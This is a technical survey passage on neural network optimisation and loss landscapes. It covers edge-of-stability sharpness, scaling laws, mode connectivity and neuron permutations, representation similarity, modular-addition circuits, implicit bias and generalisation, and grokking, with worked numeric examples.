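Real training uses small batches, and the sharpness of the full loss then usually levels off below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity, "batch sharpness", rises to 2/η and stays there for a wide range of batch sizes. To compute it, they measure the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, then average over batches, giving more weight to those with larger gradients. The smaller the batches, the further the sharpness of the full loss stays below 2/η.

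Random differences between batches also make the weights wobble, even in a flat region. To separate the two effects, Andreyev and Beneventano changed the learning rate or batch size during training. Before the batch sharpness reached 2/η, a larger learning rate or smaller batches only made the wobble bigger. Afterwards, the same change made the loss rise sharply and moved the weights into a different region. They conclude that SGD settles at points where the gradient is not zero. Their experiments used fairly small image classifiers.

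Language models behave similarly, with some exceptions. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), Cai, Huang and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. At many checkpoints, the learning rate was close to the highest at which training would be stable on a quadratic approximation of the loss. This was not the case when batches were small, or after the learning rate had dropped far enough, as it does towards the end of a typical run. Very high learning rates took training well beyond the edge of stability, and the final loss was worse.

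Cai and colleagues also found negative curvature in all their language-model runs. After the first phase of training, it was less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at a local minimum, so checkpoints with negative curvature are not at one, even if the loss has almost stopped changing. Single batches would have exaggerated the negative curvature, because the lowest eigenvalue of a batch's Hessian is on average below that of the full Hessian, so they developed a way to estimate it for the full loss. The models are small by current standards, but the result makes it doubtful that language models finish training at a minimum.

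### A loss with no lowest point

Some losses have no minimum to reach. Consider a classifier with one weight w and one training example, which assigns the correct answer the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Its cross-entropy loss is

ln(1 + e⁻ʷ)

The loss keeps falling towards zero as w increases, but never reaches it. If w starts at 0 and the steps are tiny, the weight and the training time t satisfy w + eʷ = t + 1. The weight reaches 5 at about t = 152, but doesn't reach 10 until about t = 22,000. After a long time, the loss is roughly 1/t.

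A larger network that classifies every training example correctly behaves the same way, unless weight decay limits its weights. Doubling its output weights and biases, for instance, doubles the gap between the correct answer's score and each of the other scores, which lowers the loss on every example.

The curvature also shrinks as the weights grow. In the one-weight example it is about e⁻ʷ, so it approaches zero along with the loss. This fits a 2021 finding by Cohen and colleagues that sharpness under cross-entropy typically drops at the end of training, an exception to progressive sharpening. A run can therefore appear to have settled in a flat minimum while its weights are still growing, more and more slowly.

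Language models are a less clear case. The same few words can have several continuations in the training text, and a model minimises its loss by dividing the probability between them, which it can do with finite weights. But a long passage usually occurs only once, so a big enough network could in principle memorise the continuation and give it a probability ever closer to 1. Large language models finish training long before they have memorised most of the text.

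### When the budget runs out

The developers of a large language model usually fix the number of training tokens in advance and lower the learning rate to near zero by the time the tokens run out. The loss is generally still falling when training stops, and scaling laws describe how low it gets.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

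loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reconstructed much of the data from a published graph and found that the original constants fitted it poorly. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

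For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is about 0.081 and the data term about 0.075, so the predicted loss is about 1.97. Doubling the data would lower it by 0.017, so training stopped before the model reached the lowest loss its architecture allows.

In the formula, all loss above the floor depends on size and data, and there is no term for runs that got stuck. If training often got stuck in bad minima at different loss levels, the final losses would scatter widely around the curve. They don't, so serious traps are unlikely to be common in models of this kind.

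This doesn't prove that there are no traps. A trap that raised the loss of every run by the same amount would be included in E, and one that mattered less in larger networks would be included in the size term. The floor, E, is also uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues had put it at 1.69, and the difference of 0.13 between the two estimates is almost as large as the combined size and data terms for the 70-billion-parameter model. Huang and Deng describe the mechanism behind scaling laws as still under investigation.

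### Networks that trained badly

The best-known training failure involves depth. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He and colleagues trained plain image classifiers with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10. The 56-layer network had the higher training error, even though it could have matched the 20-layer network by copying its layers and using the remaining layers to pass their input on unchanged. The larger network could therefore represent a better solution than the one training found.

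Kaiming He and colleagues fixed this problem with residual connections, which add the input of a layer or small group of layers to its output. If the weights in those layers are all zero, the input passes through unchanged. With these connections, deeper networks had lower training error, and even a network with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1%.

Physics-informed networks are a more disputed case. They learn to solve a differential equation, and their loss measures how badly the output violates it. *Characterizing Possible Failure Modes in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Krishnapriyan et al., 2021) showed that they failed on simple equations for fluid flow when the flow was fast. When training began with a slow flow and increased the speed in stages, the error was up to one or two orders of magnitude lower. As in the 56-layer case, the network could represent a far better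 solution than ordinary training found.

But Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, found landscapes that looked smooth, well-conditioned and convex near the solution. They studied only two problems, and they built the boundary conditions into the network, whereas many others add them to the loss as a penalty. They cite earlier work that found these landscapes badly conditioned, meaning far steeper in some directions than others, and work that traced failures to parts of the loss that converge at different speeds. So the difficulty may come less from physics itself than from particular equations and how people combine several goals into one loss.

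### How much of the ease is engineered

Depth causes trouble because the effects of the layers multiply. A chain of 50 weights multiplies its input by about 0.005 if every weight is 0.9, and by about 117 if every weight is 1.1. The slopes shrink or grow in much the same way. Modern initialisation methods choose the spread of the starting weights to keep signals roughly the same size from layer to layer, and normalisation layers keep correcting the size of the signals during training.

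Ghorbani and colleagues found that batch normalisation also affects the curvature, moving the few large eigenvalues back towards the rest. When they changed only how a network calculated its batch statistics, large isolated eigenvalues reappeared and training became much slower, although the largest eigenvalue was almost the same in both versions. Training speed seems to depend on how much the curvature in a few directions exceeds the curvature in the others.

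Residual connections change where training begins relative to the saddles. In the chain of three weights, the output is abcx, and small starting weights are close to the degenerate saddle at the origin. With a residual connection around each weight, the output is (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c)x. This shifts the landscape without changing its shape, so the degenerate saddle is now at (−1, −1, −1). At the origin, the network now passes its input on unchanged, and if the desired output is anything else, every slope is nonzero. Starting the original chain with all its weights at 1 would have the same effect. The correspondence is not exact for real residual blocks, because they contain activation functions.

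Kaiming He and colleagues compared plain and residual networks on the much larger ImageNet collection of photographs, using careful initialisation and batch normalisation in all of them. With 18 layers, the two types had almost the same error on new images, 27.9%. With 34 layers, the plain network's error rose to 28.5%, and its training error was also higher than with 18 layers, while the residual network's error on new images fell to 25.0%. Initialisation and normalisation were thus enough at moderate depth, but deeper networks also needed a change of architecture.

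Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their seven models might have performed well because researchers had searched for settings that SGD could handle. The same may be true of the language models behind the scaling laws, which use residual connections and normalisation throughout. Deep networks have easy loss landscapes in large part because of such choices. Someone who considered only the data, the loss function and the number of parameters would wrongly predict that the plain 56-layer network trains as well as the residual one.

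## Do separate training runs reach the same solution?

If the data, loss function and hardware determined a network's structure, two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights should produce the same structure. Trained networks can match in their loss, outputs, internal representations or weights. Each kind of match needs its own evidence, because networks with equal loss may have little else in common.

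### Equal scores, different mistakes

Separately trained copies of a large network usually reach similar losses. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) trained ten copies each of several image classifiers from different starting weights, and the losses of the copies varied by less than 10%. The clearest exceptions are tiny networks, such as the 17-neuron students that ended at several separate levels of loss.

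The outputs agree less well. In the deeper architectures that Draxler and colleagues tested, no two copies shared more than 70% of their misclassified test images. If two networks each get 700 of 10,000 images wrong, a 70% overlap means 490 shared mistakes. Only about 49 would coincide if the mistakes were independent, so the networks have a lot in common. But on 420 images, one network is still right and the other is wrong.

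Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found further evidence of such differences by averaging the predictions of separately trained networks. If the networks had computed identical functions, averaging would not have changed the error. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, a single residual network with 164 layers had a test error of 24.4%. Averaging the predictions of two such networks reduced the error to 22.0%, and averaging three reduced it to 21.0%.

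### Low-loss paths between trained networks

The weights of two separately trained networks look completely different. Averaging them entry by entry, or taking any other weighted average of the two, usually produces a useless network.

Garipov and colleagues looked for a better route. They fixed the two trained networks w₁ and w₂ as endpoints and joined them by a curve with one adjustable point θ, which is itself a full set of weights:

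(1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

At t = 0 this gives the first network and at t = 1 the second. Each training step picks a random t, measures the loss of the network at that point on the curve, and moves θ a little to lower it. The endpoints never move, so the procedure gradually bends the curve into regions of low loss. They also tried a path of two straight pieces that meet at θ. For the 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, the results were:

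| Path | Highest training loss | Highest test error |
|---|---|---|
| The two endpoints | 0.08 | 24.4% |
| Straight line | 5.53 | 98.8% |
| Smooth curve | 0.098 | 26.1% |
| Two straight pieces | 0.109 | 26.1% |

Giving each of the 100 classes the same probability results in a loss of about 4.6, so the worst network on the straight line has a higher loss than uniform guessing. A path with a single bend avoids almost the whole barrier.

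Draxler and colleagues found similar paths independently, using a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of networks between the two endpoints, adjusted each one to lower its loss while moving only at right angles to the chain, and added more networks wherever the loss between neighbours was still high. In their deepest network on CIFAR-10, the loss was 0.0005 at the endpoints and rose to 0.0026 along the path, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. The loss rose more in a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, from 0.04 to 0.30. In simple networks, this rise in loss shrank as width and depth increased.

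The two-weight network shows how an extra unit can connect separate solutions. Its solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have no low-loss path between them, because a has to pass through 0, where the loss is ½. With a second hidden unit, the output becomes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and a path can start at a₁ = b₁ = 1 with the other two weights at 0. First, a₂ moves to −1, which doesn't change the output because b₂ is 0. Then b₂ goes from 0 to −1 while b₁ goes from 1 to 0, keeping the sum of the two products at 1. The first unit no longer affects the output, so a₁ can move freely from 1 to −1. Next, b₁ goes from 0 to −1 while b₂ returns to 0, again keeping the sum at 1, and a₂ can then return to 0. The first unit has moved from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) with zero loss throughout. Draxler and colleagues give a similar argument for a small nonlinear network.

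These paths fit the theorem that very wide networks have connected sublevel sets, but a connected region can contain many different solutions. The function changes along the paths. When Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 networks along one path, the error was 21.0%, compared with 22.0% for the two endpoints alone. Huang and Deng attribute the connected valleys to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged, so symmetries can't be the whole explanation.

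### Reordering the neurons

Part of the difference between two sets of weights is only the order in which the neurons are listed. An earlier example had three hidden neurons that compute max(0, x), max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2), with output weights 1, −2 and 3. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the network gives the desired outputs 1, 0 and 2. Reordering the neurons, each with its own output weight, leaves the sum unchanged. Three neurons have 3! = 6 orderings, so six different points in the loss landscape represent the same function. All six have the same loss on the data, so the random start determines which one training reaches.

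Even networks that compute the same function can have a barrier between them. If one copy lists the neurons in the order above and the other lists them in reverse, their average has three neurons that all compute max(0, x − 1), with output weights 2, −2 and 2. It outputs 0, 2 and 4, which gives a loss of 4.5, compared with 2.5 for a network that always outputs 0. Putting the second copy's neurons in the same order as the first's removes the barrier.

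In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that most barriers between real networks arise from differences in how their neurons are ordered. They proposed that if the neurons of one network are suitably reordered, the straight line between two SGD solutions will probably have no barrier. All the solutions would then lie in essentially one basin, repeated once for every ordering.

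The right ordering is hard to find. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the number of orderings for a standard 50-layer residual network at about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ in *Git Re-Basin*. Their fastest method, weight matching, pairs neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights. For a single layer, with the order of the neighbouring layers fixed, this is a standard assignment problem that computers solve quickly. The method goes through the layers in random order, finds the best pairing for each, and repeats until no pairing changes. It takes seconds and doesn't use the training data. It is not guaranteed to find the best ordering overall, because that problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers.

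Reordering removed the barrier between simple networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it failed to remove the barrier between residual networks of ordinary width, but the barrier shrank and eventually disappeared as Ainsworth and colleagues widened the networks. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%. *REPAIR* (2022) later added a step that rescales the signals inside the averaged network, which tend to shrink when the paired neurons match imperfectly. It reports that rescaling cut the remaining barrier between aligned 50-layer networks on ImageNet from 76% to 20%. Because rescaling changes the averaged network, this reduction is weaker evidence that the two original networks were in the same basin.

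Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions with a loss barrier on the straight line between them, however their neurons are reordered. Ordinary training did not produce these solutions, so they don't contradict the conjecture, but they show that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee a single basin. Something about SGD must make matching solutions more likely. The conjecture is nearly impossible to refute by experiment, because a failed search may have missed the right ordering.

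### Is it really one basin?

A zero barrier between two networks is limited evidence for a single basin. Even if networks B and C each have an ordering that connects them to A, there may still be a barrier between B and C, and removing it may take a different ordering. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the existing evidence supports only connections between pairs, whereas a single basin would need one ordering per network that works for all of them at once. The barriers among three networks shrink with width, which suggests that such orderings may exist in some cases.

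*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening two trained networks steadily improves their average until it matches the originals, without reordering their neurons. One proposed explanation, described in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), is that the averaged network behaves like an ensemble because the two originals barely interfere with each other.

The absence of a loss barrier between two very wide networks does not prove that they learned the same features. Suppose a layer of six ReLU neurons is wide enough that network A uses only the first three and network B only the last three, with all other weights and biases at zero. Averaging the two networks' weights halves the incoming and outgoing weights of every active neuron, so each neuron contributes a quarter of what it did before. The merged network's output is therefore a quarter of the sum of the two original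 outputs. For a classifier, this ranks the classes exactly as an average of the two networks' scores would, so the merged network can be accurate even though A and B use none of the same neurons.

### More symmetries in transformers

Reordering helps less with transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because they have more symmetries. A transformer layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which can be treated as a vector. After a small rewriting of the weights, the kind of normalisation common in transformers depends only on this vector's length, not its direction. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it therefore gives exactly the same function. There are infinitely many such rotations, compared with a finite number of orderings.

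Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, searched for the best reordering and rotation together. Their method starts from weight matching and then adjusts the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss of mixtures near the midpoint. They measured these barriers between small six-layer models:

| Alignment | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Language |
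|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Reordering and rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Alignment removed the barrier for the image models but not for the language models. A rise of 0.41 in cross-entropy lowers the typical probability the model gives to the correct next word by about a third. This is far better than the 77-fold drop without alignment, but the two models are still not interchangeable. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that much larger pretrained models can also be linearly connected.

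The random start seems to have most of its influence early in training. Entezari and colleagues note that earlier work found that two runs that shared the first part of their training and then separated ended up with weights connected by a straight line of low loss, without any reordering of neurons. The order of the neurons was presumably settled before the runs separated.

### Comparing representations

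Two networks may also represent their inputs in similar ways even if their weights can't be matched, for instance because their architectures differ. A layer turns each input into a list of activations, which is its representation of that input. The lists from two networks can't be compared number by number, since their order, rotation and even length may differ. Researchers instead check whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

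One common measure compares nearest neighbours. For each input, it finds the k inputs whose representations are most similar to that input's in each network, then counts how many appear in both sets. The score is the fraction of neighbours shared, averaged over all inputs. With 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs.

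These measures can disagree. Suppose one network places a dog, a wolf, a car and a lorry at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another places them at 0, 3, 7 and 9. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the neighbour score for k = 1 is perfect. But the gap between wolf and car is nine times as large as the gap between dog and wolf in the first network and only a third larger in the second.

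Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared different kinds of models, for example by giving photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model. More capable language models matched the vision models better. But the highest neighbour scores were only about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

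*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. Part of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Depth has this effect when researchers report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best match between the deeper networks tends to be higher by chance alone.

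To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that they no longer corresponded across the two models, and measured the similarity scores that remained. After this correction, the convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. The models still agreed about which inputs are neighbours, even when one was a vision model and the other a language model, but not about the distances between those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, under which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

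Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying this correction to the best match over many layers can itself make a global trend disappear, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that neighbour and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

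The agreement about neighbours seems real, since it survives the correction. It is some evidence that data shapes representations, because it appears across different architectures. But it does not depend on the metaphysical part of the hypothesis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests more modestly that models may converge on the statistical structure behind their observations.

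### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks can also share a representation but compute with it differently. Modular addition is the best example to study because researchers have worked out the steps in detail. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed added numbers modulo 113, but a 12-hour clock is enough to explain its method.

Each number becomes an angle, with 30° per hour, and the network stores the angle's cosine and sine. To add 9 and 5, it has to combine 270° and 150°. The cosines are 0 and −0.87, and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The trigonometric identities give

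cos(270° + 150°) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock, the correct answer. The network gives each possible answer a score equal to the cosine of its angular distance from this result. The correct answer scores 1, but the neighbouring hours, 1 and 3, score 0.87. A second circle, on which each hour is a step of 150°, helps to separate them. The neighbouring hours score −0.87 on this circle, so their total across both circles is 0, and the correct answer's total is 2. The next-highest total is 1, for hours 0 and 4. Real networks use several such circles.

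*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) calls this method the clock and reports networks that use another. These networks also place the numbers on circles, but they average the two positions instead of multiplying cosines and sines. The midpoint between 9 and 5 is at (−0.43, −0.25), halfway from the centre to the edge at 210°. The midpoint between 0 and 2, which also add up to 2 on the clock, lies in the opposite direction, at 30°. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, and each of the other eleven sums has its own line. The lines divide the disc like the cuts in a pizza, and the network only has to detect which line the midpoint is on.

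ReLUs are well suited to this because two of them can compute an absolute value, max(0, u) + max(0, −u), which is the same whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. To score an answer, the network can take the midpoint's distance from the centre along that answer's line and subtract its distance from the line, computing both as absolute values. In the example, the answer 2 scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, 3 scores about 0.35, and 8 scores −0.5.

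Unlike the clock method, the pizza method works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross. The experiments used prime moduli, so no two numbers were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still give a weak signal. Additional circles with different spacing can compensate, since numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. The weakness also lets researchers tell the methods apart, because a pizza network's scores depend on how far apart the two inputs are.

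Architecture strongly influenced which method the networks learned. The clock method requires multiplying signals, which a transformer can do with attention, the operation that sets how much information to take from each position in the input. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the learned attention with a fixed average, the networks tended to learn the pizza method. Even with the same training examples, changing other settings or the starting weights could also change the method, and some networks used both at once.

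The two methods are more alike at some levels of description than at others. Both place numbers on circles and combine several circles to find the answer, and these features seem to follow from the task. They differ in how the network combines the two inputs, which the data and the loss did not determine.

So far, it is well supported only that large networks trained in the same way reach similar losses. Their outputs agree on most inputs but differ on enough of them that averaging the outputs helps. The best evidence for similar representations is that different networks tend to place the same inputs near each other, though they agree only partly. Weights can match only after allowing for reordered neurons and other symmetries, and experiments have found such matches mainly in wide networks and a few small transformers. The results on modular addition are direct evidence against the stronger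 claim that the data and the loss determine the steps of the computation, even for such a simple task.

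## Which of the many low-loss solutions does training pick?

A network can fit all its training examples and still learn nothing that helps with new ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave training images random labels, so that one picture of a dog might be labelled "lorry" and another "frog", then trained standard image classifiers on them without changing the other settings.

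Trained on random labels, a network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 but only 9.8% on new images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, another network learned 95% of the random labels. Networks could even fit images made of random pixels.

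Zhang and colleagues concluded that the reasons training is easy must differ from the reasons networks generalise, or perform well on new examples. Low training loss is therefore no evidence that a network has found structure in its data. This fits with the failures on parity, where a network has to find a rule, whereas storing a fixed list of random labels only takes enough parameters.

One traditional explanation of generalisation was that a model can represent only a limited set of functions, so a good fit is unlikely to be an accident. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this fails for deep networks because a model with such limits would have a high training error on random labels, which deep networks can memorise. Networks that memorise random labels still learn something about their inputs. According to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random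 Labels?* (2020), this training can help a network later learn from fresh images, although it can also hurt because the later layers have become too specialised.

With the real labels, solutions that fit every training image also differ greatly in how well they classify new ones. The 1.65-million-parameter network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters all over the image. Without any measures to improve generalisation, it classified 85.8% of new images correctly. A plain network with three hidden layers and slightly more parameters classified only 52.4% correctly. Both had fitted the training set perfectly, so the architecture strongly influences which solution training finds.

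Regularisation, meaning deliberate measures to improve generalisation, explains only part of why networks generalise. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off neurons) and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Removing all three lowered accuracy on new images from 77.8% to 59.8%, and restoring data augmentation alone raised it to 73.0%. Even without all three, accuracy was far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so something in ordinary training must already favour solutions that generalise.

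### One equation, two weights

The simplest example of such a preference is a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and desired output 5. It fits the example whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

which is a whole line of solutions. The gradient of half the squared error is

(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2)

so every step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (1, 2) or its opposite. A run that starts at (0, 0) can only reach the solution (1, 2). This is the solution closest to the origin, with a sum of squared weights of 5, compared with 25 at (5, 0). Training has found the solution of smallest norm although nobody asked for it, which makes this an implicit bias.

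The bias depends on the starting point. At (4, −2) the network outputs 0, as it does at (0, 0), so the loss is the same. Gradient descent from there again moves only in the direction (1, 2), but it ends at (5, 0). In general, it ends at the solution closest to where it started.

For the new inputs 1 and 0, the first solution outputs 1 and the second outputs 5. The training example doesn't determine which is right. If the true rule has weights (5, 0), the smallest-norm solution is wrong.

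Zhang and colleagues derived the same bias for any linear model with at least as many weights as examples. They also found that a small norm doesn't reliably indicate good generalisation. A smallest-norm model that fitted the MNIST digits exactly had a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets, which respond to patterns of particular sizes and orientations, halved the error but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

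### Noise, step size and flat regions

According to a popular account, noise and large steps push training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Large steps can do this at the edge of stability, where the learning rate limits the sharpness. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how noise can do it too.

Their simplest network is essentially the two-weight network. It is trained to output its input x, but each label has random noise added. The average loss is still lowest at every point on the curve ab = 1. If the labels were exact, a run with tiny steps would stop where it met the curve. With noisy labels, SGD reached the curve quickly and then drifted along it until it settled near a = b = 1 or a = b = −1.

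The reason is again that each step shrinks a² − b². With learning rate η, error e on the current example and half the squared error as the loss, the factor is

1 − η²e²x²

With exact labels, e is zero on the curve, so a² − b² stays the same there. With noisy labels, e keeps changing sign but e² stays positive, so a² − b² keeps shrinking until a² and b² are nearly equal. On the curve, they are equal only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are also its flattest points.

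The drift is slow. At the learning rate of 0.01 that Arditi and colleagues used, with one example per step, a² − b² takes about 1,700 steps to halve, while a small distance from the curve halves in 17 steps or fewer. Averaging over larger batches reduces the noise and slows the drift further.

More generally, for small learning rates, SGD behaves roughly as if it were minimising

average loss + (η/4) × average squared length of the batch gradient

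Arditi and colleagues call this the entropic loss. Where many solutions have the same average loss, the second term determines which one training reaches. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) uses the same term to prove that certain deep linear networks learn the same representation, up to rotation and scaling, even if their architectures differ.

But the second term doesn't always favour the flattest solution. Arditi and colleagues also trained networks with several inputs and outputs, and made some outputs noisier than others. If one output's noise has 16 times the variance of another's, their theory predicts that the first layer will amplify the noisier output's signal twice as much as the other's, and that the second layer will undo this. Trained networks closely matched the predictions. The flattest solutions would amplify all signals equally, because the curvature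 of the average loss does not depend on the noise. SGD therefore favours solutions with small, low-noise gradients, which are also the flattest solutions only in some cases.

The parameterisation of the weights also affects which solution training picks. Arditi and colleagues used residual connections, so setting all the weights to zero was one solution. SGD did not generally find it, even with weight decay. When they wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, the network could represent exactly the same functions as before, but the weights collapsed to zero even without weight decay.

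None of this yet explains why a network generalises, or does well on new examples. Every point on the curve ab = 1 gives the same function, and flatness would have to distinguish between different functions. Dinh and colleagues raised the best-known objection to explaining generalisation by flatness in 2017. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But it can make a minimum much sharper, just as (10, 0.1) is a much sharper minimum of the two-weight network than (1, 1). A sharp minimum can therefore generalise exactly as well as a flat one.

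Huang and Deng argue that local entropy resolves the problem. It measures how many settings near a solution have low loss, instead of the curvature at a single point. But local entropy also changes with rescaling. The strip of low loss around the curve is about seven times narrower near (10, 0.1) than near (1, 1), so a circle of fixed size contains less of it. Local entropy may help to predict which weights a noisy run reaches, but it isn't a property of the function either. One way to avoid this problem is to add up all the settings that compute the same function, wherever they are.

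### Simple functions and parameter volume

Some functions occupy far more of the parameter space than others. Suppose both weights of the two-weight network take random values between −1 and 1. Their product is within 0.01 of 0 in 5.6% of cases, but within 0.01 of ½ in only 0.7%. The function "always output 0" takes up about eight times as much volume as "output half the input", because only one of the two weights has to be small to produce it.

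Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for this bias in networks with seven binary inputs. When the parameters were set at random, simple functions appeared repeatedly. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions from such inputs to a yes or no answer, so repeats would almost never occur if all were equally likely. The upper limit on a function's probability also fell as its complexity rose. If training picked at random among the parameter settings that fit the data, it would therefore tend to pick a simple function.

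*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) tested this without gradient descent. Its "guess-and-check" method draws random weights until a network classifies all the training examples correctly. These networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained with SGD. For this kind of task, at least, the volumes of the solutions seem to account for most of the generalisation.

The method works only for very small training sets. If a random network had an independent 50% chance of getting each of 30 examples right, finding one that fits them all would take about a billion attempts. Results for a few dozen examples may not hold for millions. Peleg and Hein (2024) also compared random and trained networks that fitted small training sets, and found that the two can differ. Extra width improved generalisation, which they attributed to SGD. Extra depth made it worse in both kinds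 of network, so they attributed that to the architecture.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a mathematical version of the volume account. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, summarise it as follows. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, it shrinks roughly as

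V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the learning coefficient. In the simplest case, some parameters can change freely without affecting the loss, and the loss rises quadratically in every other direction. Then λ is half the number of parameters that matter. In the two-weight network, one direction runs along the curve ab = 1 and only the other affects the loss, so λ is ½.

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every parameter setting and updates all of them with each new example. Among solutions that fit equally well, the total probability near each one after n examples is roughly proportional to n^(−λ). Ten fewer effective parameters lower λ by 5, so with 10,000 examples they raise the probability near a solution by a factor of about 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰. Such a learner would therefore put far more probability near solutions that leave many parameters free.

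Gradient descent follows a single path from a single starting point, so it may not behave like this. Bushnaq and colleagues list further difficulties. The coefficient is well defined only at a minimum, which real training often doesn't reach. Different functions can have the same loss, so a large low-loss volume may contain many different functions. The theory also assumes unlimited data, whereas real networks have some leftover noise in their weights. The count of effective parameters depends on how much of this noise one ignores.

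They illustrate the last point with a single weight and the loss c²w² + w⁴. If c = 0.1, the fourth-power term dominates at losses well above 0.0001, and the weight counts as half a parameter. At much lower losses, the quadratic term dominates, and the weight counts as one parameter. Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring volumes at a chosen loss level and counting only parameter settings that reproduce the network's own outputs, but how to choose the level is an open problem.

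### Grokking

The network that learned modular addition had memorised its training examples long before it could answer unseen sums. Power and colleagues discovered this kind of delay in 2022 and called it grokking. Grokking is a useful test for all these accounts, because a better fit to the training examples can't explain the later improvement on unseen sums.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, for example, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network solved at least 99% of its training problems in under 1,000 steps, but for tens of thousands of steps afterwards it solved almost none of the problems it had not seen. After about 79,000 steps, it solved 99% of those too.

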